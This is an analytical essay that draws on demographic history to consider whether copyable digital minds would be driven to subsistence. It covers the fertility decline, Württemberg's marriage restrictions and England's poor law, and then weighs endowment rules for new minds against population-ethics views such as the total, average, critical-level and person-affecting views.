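Parents who want two surviving children may have four or five if they expect some to die. When more children survive, parents can reach the same family size with fewer births. But this explanation doesn't always fit the timing. In England, births began to fall in the 1870s, while infant mortality stayed high until about 1900. Falling mortality also explains fewer births better than it explains fewer surviving children, and the number of survivors determines whether a population grows.

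A creator worried about losing a digital mind could store a backup instead of running spare copies. Backups would prevent some unnecessary copying, but they wouldn't stop a creator from making a thousand copies to use as workers.

#### Contraception

Better contraception lets people have only the children they want, but it can't fully explain the fall in western Europe's birth rates, because most of that fall came before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Couples had relied heavily on withdrawal and abstinence, so the wish for smaller families must also have mattered.

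Digital minds would start with the equivalent of perfect contraception, since nobody would copy one unintentionally except through theft or a technical mistake. Among humans, control over births has usually led to fewer births because many people want small families. The same control would lead to more digital minds if their creators wanted as many as they could profitably employ.

#### Norms and women's bargaining power

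Birth rates began to fall in France in the late eighteenth century, long before they did in England, which was richer and more industrial. This suggests that ideas about family size can change even when income and schooling contribute little. Bouscasse and colleagues also mention women's growing bargaining power within marriage as a possible cause. Women bear the risks of pregnancy and have usually done most of the childcare, so they often have more reason than their husbands to want fewer children.

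Copying involves no pregnancy, so this conflict would disappear. A norm against making many copies could still develop, perhaps because people disliked meeting a thousand versions of themselves. But a norm of having fewer children can lower the human birth rate even if a few families ignore it, because those families can raise only a limited number of children, whereas a few minds willing to be copied could fill every job.

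### Could large families take over again?

Low birth rates might be temporary if some groups keep having large families and their children do the same. Hanson cites the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, who he says had averaged nine children per family for a century. If such a group kept growing while the rest of the population didn't, it would eventually become the majority.

A hypothetical example shows what this argument requires. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a group whose numbers quadruple every generation, while everyone else just replaces themselves. If every child stays in the group and has a large family, the group outnumbers everyone else after seven generations, or about 200 years.

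If half of the children leave and adopt ordinary family sizes, the group never makes up more than a third of the population, because those who leave keep adding to the majority. But the group still doubles every generation, and in the long run so does the whole population. If three quarters leave, the group stops growing and remains a tiny minority. Partly inherited fertility is therefore enough to sustain growth only if, in each generation, the children who keep up the tradition outnumber the parents.

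The group must also keep having large families. Hutterite families have become much smaller since the mid-twentieth century, even though the community has survived. A model that treats fertility as a fixed trait of a group would not account for such a change.

Hanson acknowledges that people might pick up values from outside their families, but replies that a willingness to accept such values may be partly inherited, in which case selection would favour people who resist them. This is plausible over a very long period, but it requires social conditions to stay stable enough for selection to work. Hanson expected the economy to grow faster than people could possibly reproduce, so wealth per head would keep rising at least until someone invented artificial wombs or resources or new knowledge began to run out.

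Copying makes the argument much stronger, because a new copy shares the original's attitude to being copied. Hanson suspects that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from the others, even in its values. But if a mind made 100 copies and 98 of them refused to make any more, the other two could still double the lineage.

### What if a population could double in days?

In the worked example, 25,000 minds earn 20 a year each, twice their running cost. If creators could double the population every five days, it would reach 100,000 after ten days, and the wage would fall to 10, which is the running cost. An English wage at twice its resting level would have taken more than a century to fall halfway back to that level.

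Technical progress could hardly keep up with a digital population that doubles every five days. Each doubling lowers the wage by 29%, so productivity would have to rise by 41% every five days to keep the wage at 20. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, England could sustain a doubled wage with productivity growth of 3% per decade. If the fixed factor received only 5% of income, as natural resources do today, the digital economy would need productivity growth of 3.5% every five days, still far faster than any in the historical record.

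English history supports the claim that wages fall when the number of workers grows and a necessary input stays fixed. It gives much less support to the hope that digital minds would escape subsistence as English workers did, because that escape depended on the population growing slowly even when wages were high. It also cannot show where digital wages would settle. The level at which human incomes settled depended on marriage, disease and the cost of children, while for digital minds it would depend on what their creators had to pay and how much of it they could get back.

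How fast the wage fell would depend on how quickly factories could make hardware. Trammell and Korinek's figures imply that the number of brain-like minds Nvidia's chips could run has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, the population in the example would take twenty months to grow from 25,000 to 100,000. During those months, creators competing for scarce hardware would probably bid up its price, so the minds could lose their surplus well before the wage reached 10.

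## What happened when people had to prove means before marrying?

The closest human precedents for endowment rules are attempts to stop couples from having children they couldn't support. In north-west Europe, couples customarily waited to marry until they could afford a household. In parts of nineteenth-century Germany and Austria, local councils could forbid poor couples to marry at all. England took nearly the opposite approach and made each parish support its poor, including labourers with large families.

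### Waiting to afford a household

In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal described what historians now call the European marriage pattern. West of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, women usually married in their mid-twenties or later, at least a tenth of them never married, and most couples lived apart from their parents. Hajnal thought informal expectations sustained the pattern. Neighbours might disapprove of couples who married without the means to live independently, but they couldn't prevent them from marrying.

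Married couples made little effort to limit births, so a woman's age at marriage largely determined how many children she had. For example, a woman who had a child every two years until she was 40 would have ten if she married at 20 and seven if she married at 26. In *How the West Invented Fertility Restriction*, Voigtländer and Voth estimate that late marriage and lifelong celibacy reduced births by up to a third between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries, and that this raised average wages significantly.

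If couples waited until they could afford a household, marriages should have become rarer when food was expensive. *Institutions and Demographic Responses to Shocks* (Guinnane and Ogilvie, 2008) tests this for the small town of Wildberg and the village of Ebhausen, in the south German state of Württemberg, and compares the results with David Weir's earlier estimates for England and France. For 1740 to 1789, the table shows the effect of a 10% rise in grain prices.

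| Place | Marriages lost over four years, as a share of a normal year's total |
|---|---|
| Wildberg | 7.8% |
| France | 6.1% |
| Ebhausen | 2.0% |
| England | 1.1% |

Wildberg had only about 1,500 inhabitants, so chance may have affected its figure more than the figures for whole countries. The weak English response fits the evidence that higher wages added little to England's population growth. A custom of late marriage can keep births low without making them follow income closely.

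Marriages in eighteenth-century Wildberg responded even more to deaths. When the death rate rose by 10%, marriages rose by 8% over the next four years, a much stronger response than in England or France. Couples in Württemberg often had to inherit land or a workshop before they could marry, and the local guild had to accept the husband as a master. Marriage depended on a vacancy, so the system worked more like a quota than a price.

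Before 1795, births within marriage hardly responded to grain prices. Ohler (2024), in *Malthus in Germany?*, also finds that marriage was important, using family records of 150,000 people in the rural county of Wittgenstein. The richest families had about one more child than the poorer ones, mostly because the women married earlier. This difference began to disappear around 1800.

Some economists go further and credit the marriage pattern with Europe's economic growth. Dennison and Ogilvie, in *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, tested this with 4,705 observations from 39 countries on women's age at marriage, lifelong celibacy and the make-up of households. If the pattern caused growth, it should have been most pronounced in England and the Netherlands, which had the most successful economies in Europe before 1800. But both were moderate cases. After adjusting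 for period and type of study, Dennison and Ogilvie found that Danish women married 2.4 years later than English women. Women in eleven countries married significantly later than English women. All eleven countries industrialised after England, and all except the Netherlands grew more slowly.

This is good evidence that late marriage wasn't enough to make an economy grow. It is weaker evidence on whether late marriage raised the level of wages, which is what an endowment rule is meant to do. People in a stagnant economy may marry late because they are poor, and they might be even poorer if they married young.

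### Laws against marrying poor

Couples in Württemberg needed official permission to marry, and communities had enforced versions of this requirement for centuries. Lipp's *Das Zwangszölibat der Mittellosen* (The Forced Celibacy of the Poor) describes how the state relaxed its restrictions soon after 1800, then reintroduced them after mass poverty followed the hunger crisis of 1816–17. A law of 1833 made them part of the rules on local citizenship, and the state tightened them in 1852. Communities pressed for the restrictions because they had to pay for poor relief.

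To get permission, a couple had to show they had an independent trade, a farm or enough capital. A factory job didn't count, because the factory could dismiss the worker at any time. In this respect, the law was stricter than a bare-running-cost rule that accepts a job offer as proof of means. Councils also considered character and could turn away anyone they thought wasteful or disreputable.

Workers who had moved to find a job also had to buy citizenship if they wanted to settle permanently in their new community. It cost 600 gulden in a small place and 1,000 to 1,500 in the town of Esslingen, plus a tenth more for each child. Factory workers earned 180 to 250 gulden a year. At the top of that range, someone who saved a tenth of their wages would need 24 years to save 600 gulden.

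Lipp describes the case of Magdalene Schneider, a pregnant maid who applied in December 1858 to marry her long-standing fiancé, a bricklayer. She had no property, and he had land worth 100 gulden and 95 gulden in cash. Her village council refused. Six months later she had a daughter, and the authorities locked her up for two days for it. The couple then applied in his village, which also refused. They appealed to a higher authority and got permission after two years, by which time they had a second child.

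### Did the laws prevent marriages?

Lipp reports that councils blocked about 6% to 8% of marriages in Württemberg. The historian Klaus-Jürgen Matz, who found a refusal rate of about 6%, doubted that the laws had much effect. Refusals ranged from 0.35% of permitted marriages in Stuttgart to more than 9% in some rural districts.

*A Two-Tiered Demographic System* (Guinnane and Ogilvie, 2013) points out that the refusal rate is a poor measure of the laws' effect. It may count couples like Schneider and her fiancé, who eventually married, and it leaves out people who saw what had happened to their neighbours and never applied. In 1861, a liberal official suggested that many people who wanted to marry didn't dare to ask.

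Marriage ages are also inconclusive. In several Württemberg villages, women's average age at first marriage peaked between 1850 and 1874, when the restrictions were at their strictest or had only just ended. But Müller, in *Heiratsalter und Ehehindernisse in Stuttgart-Feuerbach im 19. und frühen 20. Jahrhundert*, finds that ages in Feuerbach, a wine-growing village near Stuttgart, were already rising between 1807 and 1832, when no restrictions were in force. Müller attributes this rise to economic pressure. Marriage ages there began to fall only after the restrictions ended, which suggests that the law may have reinforced a delay that had already begun.

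The best evidence comes from the repeal of Württemberg's marriage controls, which the state began to relax in 1862 and abolished at the start of 1871. Guinnane and Ogilvie used parish registers to follow the communities of Wildberg, Ebhausen and Auingen from 1558 to 1914. Marriages boomed in all three after the repeal and then fell back to their earlier level, as one would expect if a backlog of couples had been waiting. Lipp writes that some had waited more than twenty years and married in their forties or fifties, when they already had several children.

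Other changes came at around the same time as the repeal. Württemberg abolished its guilds in 1864, the railway reached the Wildberg area around 1870, and a war with France ended in 1871. In a rough statistical test, Guinnane and Ogilvie found that marriages in Wildberg and Ebhausen rose well above their trend from the early 1860s to the late 1870s, while the result for Auingen was less clear. They don't regard this as a proper test of the law.

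In *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany* (1967), the demographer John Knodel compared states that had already dropped their restrictions with those that kept them until unification, which helps separate the effects of the law from events that affected all of Germany. He found that the laws had measurably reduced the proportion of people who were married. Together with the boom in the three communities, this makes it hard to believe that the restrictions were only symbolic.

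### Children outside marriage

The laws were much less successful at preventing births. Lipp reports that the share of children born outside marriage in Württemberg rose from about 10% in the 1830s to 18% by the end of the 1850s, and to more than 30% in some areas. Guinnane and Ogilvie put the share at about 12% in the 1830s and 1840s and 16% in the late 1850s. In 1850 it was 12.9% in Württemberg and 6% in West Prussia, where people could marry freely.

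Within four years of the repeal, the share of births outside marriage in Württemberg had fallen from 18% to 8%. In the three communities it dropped by about half at once. Part of the fall came from newly married couples having more children, which raised the total number of births. But that alone would have brought the share down to 8% only if total births had more than doubled, from 100 to 225 for every 18 outside marriage. Many couples who would previously have had their next child outside marriage must therefore have married first.

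Knodel concluded that the laws had been far less effective at limiting reproduction than at limiting marriage. Müller likewise found that the laws failed to reduce the birth rate in Feuerbach, where illegitimate births and conceptions before marriage rose dramatically.

The effect on population would probably have been small. If, for example, councils had stopped 8% of couples from marrying, and those couples had half as many children as married ones, total births would have fallen by only 4%. The custom of late marriage could reduce births much more because it affected almost everyone, rich or poor.

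Marriage laws weren't the only cause of births outside marriage. Halla (2017), in *Economic Origins of Cultural Norms*, finds that such births were more common in parts of the Austro-Hungarian Empire where farmers mainly raised animals than where they grew crops. The type of farming may explain some lasting differences between regions, but it can't easily explain why Württemberg's rate halved so soon after the repeal.

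### Insiders and outsiders

Guinnane and Ogilvie argue that the controls created two groups: insiders, who could marry, though usually late, and outsiders, who had to stay single or leave. Married women in their twenties had a child about every two years, but in some periods up to half of all children died before they were five. Among outsiders, men left more often than women, and by 1800 the share of women in Wildberg who never married was 22%. Guilds excluded these women from most trades, so many lived by spinning for very low pay or by day labour.

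Outsiders had fewer children than insiders, and those children were more likely to die young. In all three communities, the registers list children of unmarried mothers as stillborn about twice as often as other children. The combined effect on population growth may have been similar to England's, where more people married but each couple had fewer children. If so, Württemberg's legal ban did great harm for a result that England achieved without one.

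The people who approved marriages often had an interest in refusing them. In 1625, for example, the bailiff and court in Ebhausen rejected a man who wanted to settle there and marry a local woman, because his craft already had too many members. Keeping him out protected existing craftsmen from competition, whether or not he could have supported a family. Widows who already had a household became more attractive partners, and some in nineteenth-century Wildberg remarried in their forties.

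Mantl studied similar restrictions in Tyrol and Vorarlberg, Austria, covering the period from 1820 to 1920. Politicians there blamed overpopulation and poverty on a rise in marriages among the lower classes. But the restrictions affected people most in places where they already married late and seldom. New wage earners were also delaying or forgoing marriage because they couldn't afford it. Mantl concludes that the laws did more to preserve social inequality than to address the supposed causes of poverty. Many couples contested the decisions, and the regional governor's office handled 1,692 appeals between 1860 and 1870.

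#### Sending the cost elsewhere

A community could save money without reducing poverty by sending poor people elsewhere. Larger towns in Württemberg expelled unmarried women who came from other places as soon as they became pregnant, so that the women's home communities would have to support the children. Lipp discusses 2,634 expulsions between 1853 and 1862, of which about a quarter were for sex outside marriage and another quarter for a disreputable way of life.

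Emigration served the same purpose. When Antonia Wittel, a tailor's daughter, couldn't get permission to marry, she left for America with her fiancé and the youngest of her three children. Her village, glad to be rid of someone who might need poor relief, paid for the journey.

It is hard to say how many people left because of the marriage laws. Guinnane and Ogilvie infer steady emigration because births in the three communities usually exceeded deaths by more than the population grew. But Wildberg shrank from about 1,800 people in 1850 to 1,300 in 1900, and Ebhausen from 1,600 to 1,200. People evidently kept leaving after they were free to marry, so poor prospects at home must have been an important reason too.

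Expulsion may also have made communities look healthier than they were. In the eighteenth century, higher grain prices increased deaths in Wildberg and Ebhausen by less than Guinnane and Ogilvie expected in such a poor region. They suggest that communities had sent away some of the people most likely to die, whose deaths then went unrecorded or appeared in another parish's books. Similarly, a region with a strict endowment rule could report high average incomes because it had forced its poorest minds to run elsewhere.

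### England's child allowances

From the reign of Elizabeth I, English parishes had to support their poor from local taxes. After 1795, many also paid allowances to labourers with large families. Historians call this system the Old Poor Law because a stricter one replaced it in 1834.

Malthus thought poor relief created the poverty it was supposed to relieve. If the parish helped feed their children, labourers had less reason to wait before marrying. Their larger families would then push food prices up and wages down, so more people would need relief.

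Boyer (1989), in *Malthus was right after all*, tested the first step of this argument by comparing parishes in south-east England between 1826 and 1830. Birth rates were related to child allowances, and also to incomes and the availability of housing, as Malthus had claimed. But a parish with many large families might have had more reason to introduce allowances, so the effect could run partly from births to allowances.

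Other researchers disagree with Malthus. Relief varied greatly from place to place before 1834. Clark and Page used this variation in *Welfare reform, 1834* to look for the harms that Malthus and other economists had alleged, and found no evidence of any. Marriage data can't easily settle the disagreement, because no English census before 1851 recorded the population by age, sex and marital status (*Malthus and the Poor Law*). Historians therefore can't check directly whether people married younger where relief was more generous.

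Boyer's result makes it plausible that allowances led to some extra births, but Malthus's larger claim that relief made the country poorer has little support. A labourer's allowance only helped with the cost of a child, who would need years of care before earning a full wage. A creator who could collect a digital mind's payments from a common fund would have a much stronger reason to make another one.

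*The new poor law and the health of the population* (2026) estimates that parishes' cuts to poor relief after 1834 raised deaths at ages one to four by 8% to 10% and reduced life expectancy at birth in rural England and Wales by 2% to 4%. These estimates fit the reformers' policy of reducing allowances for larger families. Whatever their effect on future births, the cuts harmed children who were already alive. A state that wanted to stop a common fund from encouraging copying should therefore end payments for new minds but continue to support existing ones.

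### Applying the precedents to digital minds

German couples could evade the marriage laws openly, because the laws restricted weddings and couples could have children without marrying. Lawmakers could repeat this mistake by requiring an endowment only for minds that creators register as legal persons. Creators would then leave minds unregistered, and those minds would have neither money nor legal protection. It would be better to apply the rule to anyone who runs a mind, whatever the mind's legal status.

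Punishing evasion could also harm the minds the rule is meant to protect. When the Württemberg authorities jailed or expelled unmarried parents, they took time and money from families that had little to spare.

A fixed endowment would leave officials less room for favouritism than councils had when they judged whether a couple had enough to marry. But someone still has to set the amount, and existing workers gain when it is high, because the creation of new minds then stops at a higher wage. Minds that already have work could vote for an increase and claim to be protecting newcomers, much as guild masters could turn away competitors in the name of preventing poverty. An independent body might set the amount more fairly, especially if it had to consider people who wanted to create a mind but couldn't afford to.

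The German laws can't show how newcomers would fare if they started life with property. A couple who passed the test kept their money and could legally lose it the next day, and their child received nothing. English child allowances were closer to an endowment because they helped support the child, but parishes paid for them from taxes and could reduce them later.

The comparison also fails on timing. A woman who married at 28 instead of 22 permanently lost six years in which she could have had children within marriage. But a creator who spends six years saving for endowments can still make every copy as soon as the money is ready.

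## Would a population at subsistence be badly off?

Marriage laws and endowment rules both rest on the assumption that life at subsistence is bad enough to justify preventing births. This is easy to believe of poor humans, because living on very little has usually meant hunger, cold and disease. A digital mind with an income of 10 and a running cost of 10 also has nothing to spare, but it doesn't necessarily suffer. Its income pays for hardware and energy, and how its life feels depends on what the hardware is running.

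### What running cost would pay for

A digital mind doesn't need food. Shulman and Bostrom add that it needn't put up with pollution, disease or ageing, and that virtual goods tend to cost less than the physical goods that meet the same needs. Once someone has designed a virtual house, copying it for another mind costs very little. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) pictures emulations working in mountaintop palaces or on beaches, free from noise, drafts and insects.

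Bostrom thinks such comforts matter less than they seem to, because owners could adjust a worker's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. In an unregulated economy, investors would choose the most profitable mood, so workers' happiness would depend on whether it made them more productive.

Human experience gives some grounds for optimism. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness has suited humans in most times and occupations, it might suit human-like workers too. But Bostrom points out that cheerfulness may have helped our ancestors mainly by showing others that they were healthy and well liked, which might be no use to an employer. The most productive worker might be an anxious one who thought only about avoiding mistakes. He compares the worst case to running on a steep treadmill with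 no break until death, 49 years later. But he also says that joyful eagerness might work best in most jobs, in which case the same economy could be close to paradise.

Shulman and Bostrom explain why a designed mind could feel much better than a human does. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction as much, so natural selection may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Boredom and tolerance also dull our pleasures. A designer who cared about the mind's happiness could leave both out, but an investor would keep boredom if it led workers to find better methods.

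### Hanson's defence of subsistence lives

In passages from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson defends subsistence lives by pointing out that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and still are for a billion people. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear that their child would share this fate. That's true, but anyone who thinks a life at subsistence can't be worth living must also think that most people who have ever lived had lives not worth living.

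Hanson also expects poverty to be less painful for emulations than it was for those people. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, quotes his forecast that emulations in virtual reality will "never experience hunger, disease, or intense pain". Most jobs would be at least modestly mentally challenging. Since most emulations would be poor, poverty wouldn't carry the low status it does in a rich society.

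Caplan expects creators to threaten digital minds with pain. Even if Hanson is right that threatening skilled workers this way would rarely be profitable, their comfort would still depend on what was profitable, unless a law protected it.

In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, a commenter who was evidently Hanson wrote that having a low wage is not like being a slave, and that emulations would live in surroundings we'd consider luxurious. Others replied that there is a limit to how much luxury can benefit a mind, and that workers who were indifferent to it would outcompete any who found it distracting. The first commenter also argued that universal abundance requires strict limits on population growth, and so means abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who don't. This is mistaken if taken literally, because nobody experiences the poverty of never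 existing, but one can still think it is good to create happy lives.

Asking the minds whether their lives were good might not give a reliable answer. In *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, Marsh (2014) considers research suggesting that people are unreliable judges of their own lives, and argues that, if so, many people may be poorly placed to create others. A creator could also design digital minds to give the answer the creator wants.

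### Consent that a creator can select or design

An employer who finds one person willing to work for no more than the cost of running them can fill a whole trade with copies of that person. Every worker in the trade then consents, but this shows only that the employer found one person who would. The exploited underclass that Bostrom and Shulman warn of could arise this way without anyone making threats or editing minds.

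Another participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion pointed out that egoists who didn't identify with their copies might allow copying with few or no assurances about how the copies would live. The copies would remember agreeing to this, but they, rather than the original person, would have to do the work.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. They also want creators to design minds that are likely to approve of having been created, but they don't regard that approval as enough, because a creator can engineer it.

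Designing a mind that enjoys its work isn't necessarily wrong. Shulman and Bostrom note that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default. They also suggest that a well-designed mind might have no hidden desires that its job would frustrate. Such a mind's consent would still be weak evidence that its job was good, but its enjoyment would be real. Another creator might make a mind that agreed to everything without enjoying any of it. Both minds could give the same answers in an interview, so inspectors would need a way to examine their internal workings.

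### Living without reserves

Even a contented mind is in danger if its income only just covers its running cost. If that cost is 10 a year and the mind is out of work for one month in twelve, it earns about 9.2 and can't pay for its last month of hardware. Saving one year's running cost would take about 14 years at 5% interest on an income of 10.5, but only six months on an income of 30.

Creators might also delete minds often to make room for newer ones. If 100,000 minds are running at any time, there are 1.2 million deaths a year when each mind lasts a month, compared with 1,250 when each lasts eighty years. Shulman and Bostrom say that if death is bad in itself, and not only because it cuts off further good life, rapid turnover increases the harm per year of life. This could make the larger population worse even if its members were happy while they ran.

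Competition might also change what minds are like. Scott Alexander argues in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) that if minds can edit themselves and each other, intense competition will eliminate everything that isn't maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. In his view, minds could choose to keep these things, but those that did would die. This seems too strong if friendship and rest improve people's work, as Hanson maintains, and competition wouldn't eliminate a pleasure that didn't reduce productivity. Still, a mind with an income of 10 can't afford a hobby that takes time away from its job, whereas one that receives 30 a year from a trust can.

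### An economy with nobody to benefit

*The future of human evolution* (Bostrom 2004) explores scenarios in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain might disappear because artificial agents work better with some other system of motivation, such as an explicit representation of their goals. The workers might even stop being conscious. This could happen if purpose-built AI replaced emulations, or if emulations gradually changed until they no longer resembled human minds. Alexander's title comes from "A Disneyland with no children", Bostrom's name for the extreme case of a society full of technological marvels with no conscious being to enjoy them.

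Nobody knows whether consciousness makes a worker less productive. If it does, competition could remove it without anyone noticing, because output would keep growing.

An endowment rule could make this outcome more likely. In the worked example, an endowment of 600 costs the creator of a conscious lawyer 30 a year in lost interest. An unconscious program that needs the same hardware costs 10 a year and requires no endowment. Creators would therefore have a reason to remove consciousness or deny its presence. Removing it would be a benefit if the conscious lawyers would have been miserable, but a loss if they would have been happy and it is good to create happy lives.

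### Comparing two populations

In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson cites a study of how people judge possible futures for 2050. The participants cared mainly about how warm and moral future people would be, and little about population, pleasure or poverty. By contrast, population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people, deals mostly with numbers and welfare.

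In the worked example, free entry leads to 100,000 minds with incomes of 10 each, and an endowment of 600 leads to about 11,100 minds with incomes of 30 each if creators may take the whole wage. To rank these populations, we need to assume something about how income affects welfare. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the mind living it. Let *b* be the welfare of a mind whose income just covers its running cost, and suppose each extra unit of income adds one point. Welfare is then *b* per mind in the larger population and *b* + 20 in the smaller one.

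On the total view, the population with more total welfare is better. A critical-level view also adds up welfare, but first subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of each life. Creating a mind therefore improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds that level. The table uses a critical level of 5.

| Welfare at 10 and at 30 | Total view: 100,000 minds | Total view: 11,100 minds | Critical level: 100,000 minds | Critical level: 11,100 minds |
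|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and 15 | −500,000 | 167,000 | −1,000,000 | 111,000 |
| 0 and 20 | 0 | 222,000 | −500,000 | 167,000 |
| 5 and 25 | 500,000 | 278,000 | 0 | 222,000 |
| 10 and 30 | 1,000,000 | 333,000 | 500,000 | 278,000 |

#### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

The larger population has nine times as many minds, so on the total view it is better if a life at running cost is worth more than a ninth of a life at 30. Under the assumptions above, this is true when *b* is greater than 2.5.

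The ranking can change if income affects welfare differently. Suppose minds use extra money only to run faster, so a mind with an income of 30 experiences three years of life in the time a mind with an income of 10 experiences one. Its life is then worth three times as much, not nine, and the larger population is better whenever life on an income that only covers running costs is good at all.

The figures also leave out the owners of the energy sites, who collect 1,000,000 a year in rent with the larger population and 333,000 with the smaller. If an extra unit of income were worth as much to a rich owner as to a poor worker, including the owners would make the larger population better even with *b* at zero. That assumption is hard to believe for an owner who already has hundreds of units a year.

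The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, on the total view, any population of people with excellent lives is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers regard it as a strong objection to the total view.

The choice between the two digital populations differs from Parfit's case in two ways. Parfit can make his larger population as big as the argument needs, but the worked example fixes the ratio at nine to one. If a life at running cost were worth 1 and a life at 30 were worth 21, the larger population would have to be 21 times the size of the smaller to match its total value. Parfit also stipulates that lives in his larger population are barely worth living, whereas minds at running cost might be very happy. If so, it wouldn't be repugnant to prefer the larger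 population.

The larger population might also consist mostly of copies of a few individuals. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person. But they think running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Someone who disagreed would give less weight to the larger population, at least until the copies' lives diverged.

The total view doesn't always favour the bare-running-cost rule. If *b* is zero and we leave out the owners, total welfare is highest with an endowment of 400, which supports 25,000 minds with incomes of 20 each. If *b* is 2.5, the best endowment is 300, which supports 44,400 minds with incomes of 15 each. If *b* is 5 or more, an endowment rule that raises incomes above running cost reduces total welfare. So a supporter of the total view would want to know how minds at running cost feel before choosing a rule.

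#### The average and critical-level views

On the average view, the better population is the one with higher average welfare. The smaller population is therefore better in every row of the table, and would be as long as income improves welfare at all. On this view, the best endowment rule is the strictest one available, perhaps an equal share in trust, and it would usually be bad to create a mind whose life would be worse than average. That seems too strict when the new mind would be very happy and would harm nobody. Worse, if every existing mind were in agony, adding minds in slightly less agony would count as an improvement because it would raise the average.

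With a critical level of 5, the larger population is better only if *b* is above 7.5. If *b* is zero, the best endowment is 600, the same as under the sufficiency rule. The critical-level view avoids Parfit's original conclusion because adding lives worth less than 5 makes an outcome worse, however many are added. But it also ranks 100,000 good lives worth 1 each below 10,000 bad lives worth −20 each. The endowment it recommends also depends heavily on the critical level chosen.

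#### Person-affecting views

On a strict person-affecting view, only effects on those who already exist matter. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, the ranking in the worked example depends on who owns the energy sites. If the original 1,000 minds own them equally, each has 1,010 a year under free entry and about 363 under the endowment rule, so the larger population is better for them. An original mind with no property lives on its wage, so it is better off under the endowment rule, where the wage is 30 rather than 10.

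This view supports an endowment rule only to protect existing workers. The newcomers' poverty doesn't count when lawmakers choose the rule, though it does once the newcomers exist. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject such a strict view, because it also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder version gives existing people extra weight but still counts everyone else.

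An asymmetric view gives us strong reasons not to create miserable minds but no reason to create happy ones for their own sake. On this view, the larger population is clearly worse if *b* is negative. If *b* is positive, the newcomers' welfare makes neither population better, so the comparison depends on the effects on existing minds.

In some versions, happy lives can still offset miserable ones, and we must keep the total above zero. A few terrible lives could then push the total below zero. Suppose life at running cost is usually worth 5, but one life in twenty goes badly wrong and is worth −100. The larger population's total is then −25,000. If the smaller population has the same failure rate and its other lives are worth 25, its total is about 208,000.

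Someone who holds an asymmetric view therefore has reason to prefer the endowment of 600, even if most minds whose income only covered their running cost would be content.
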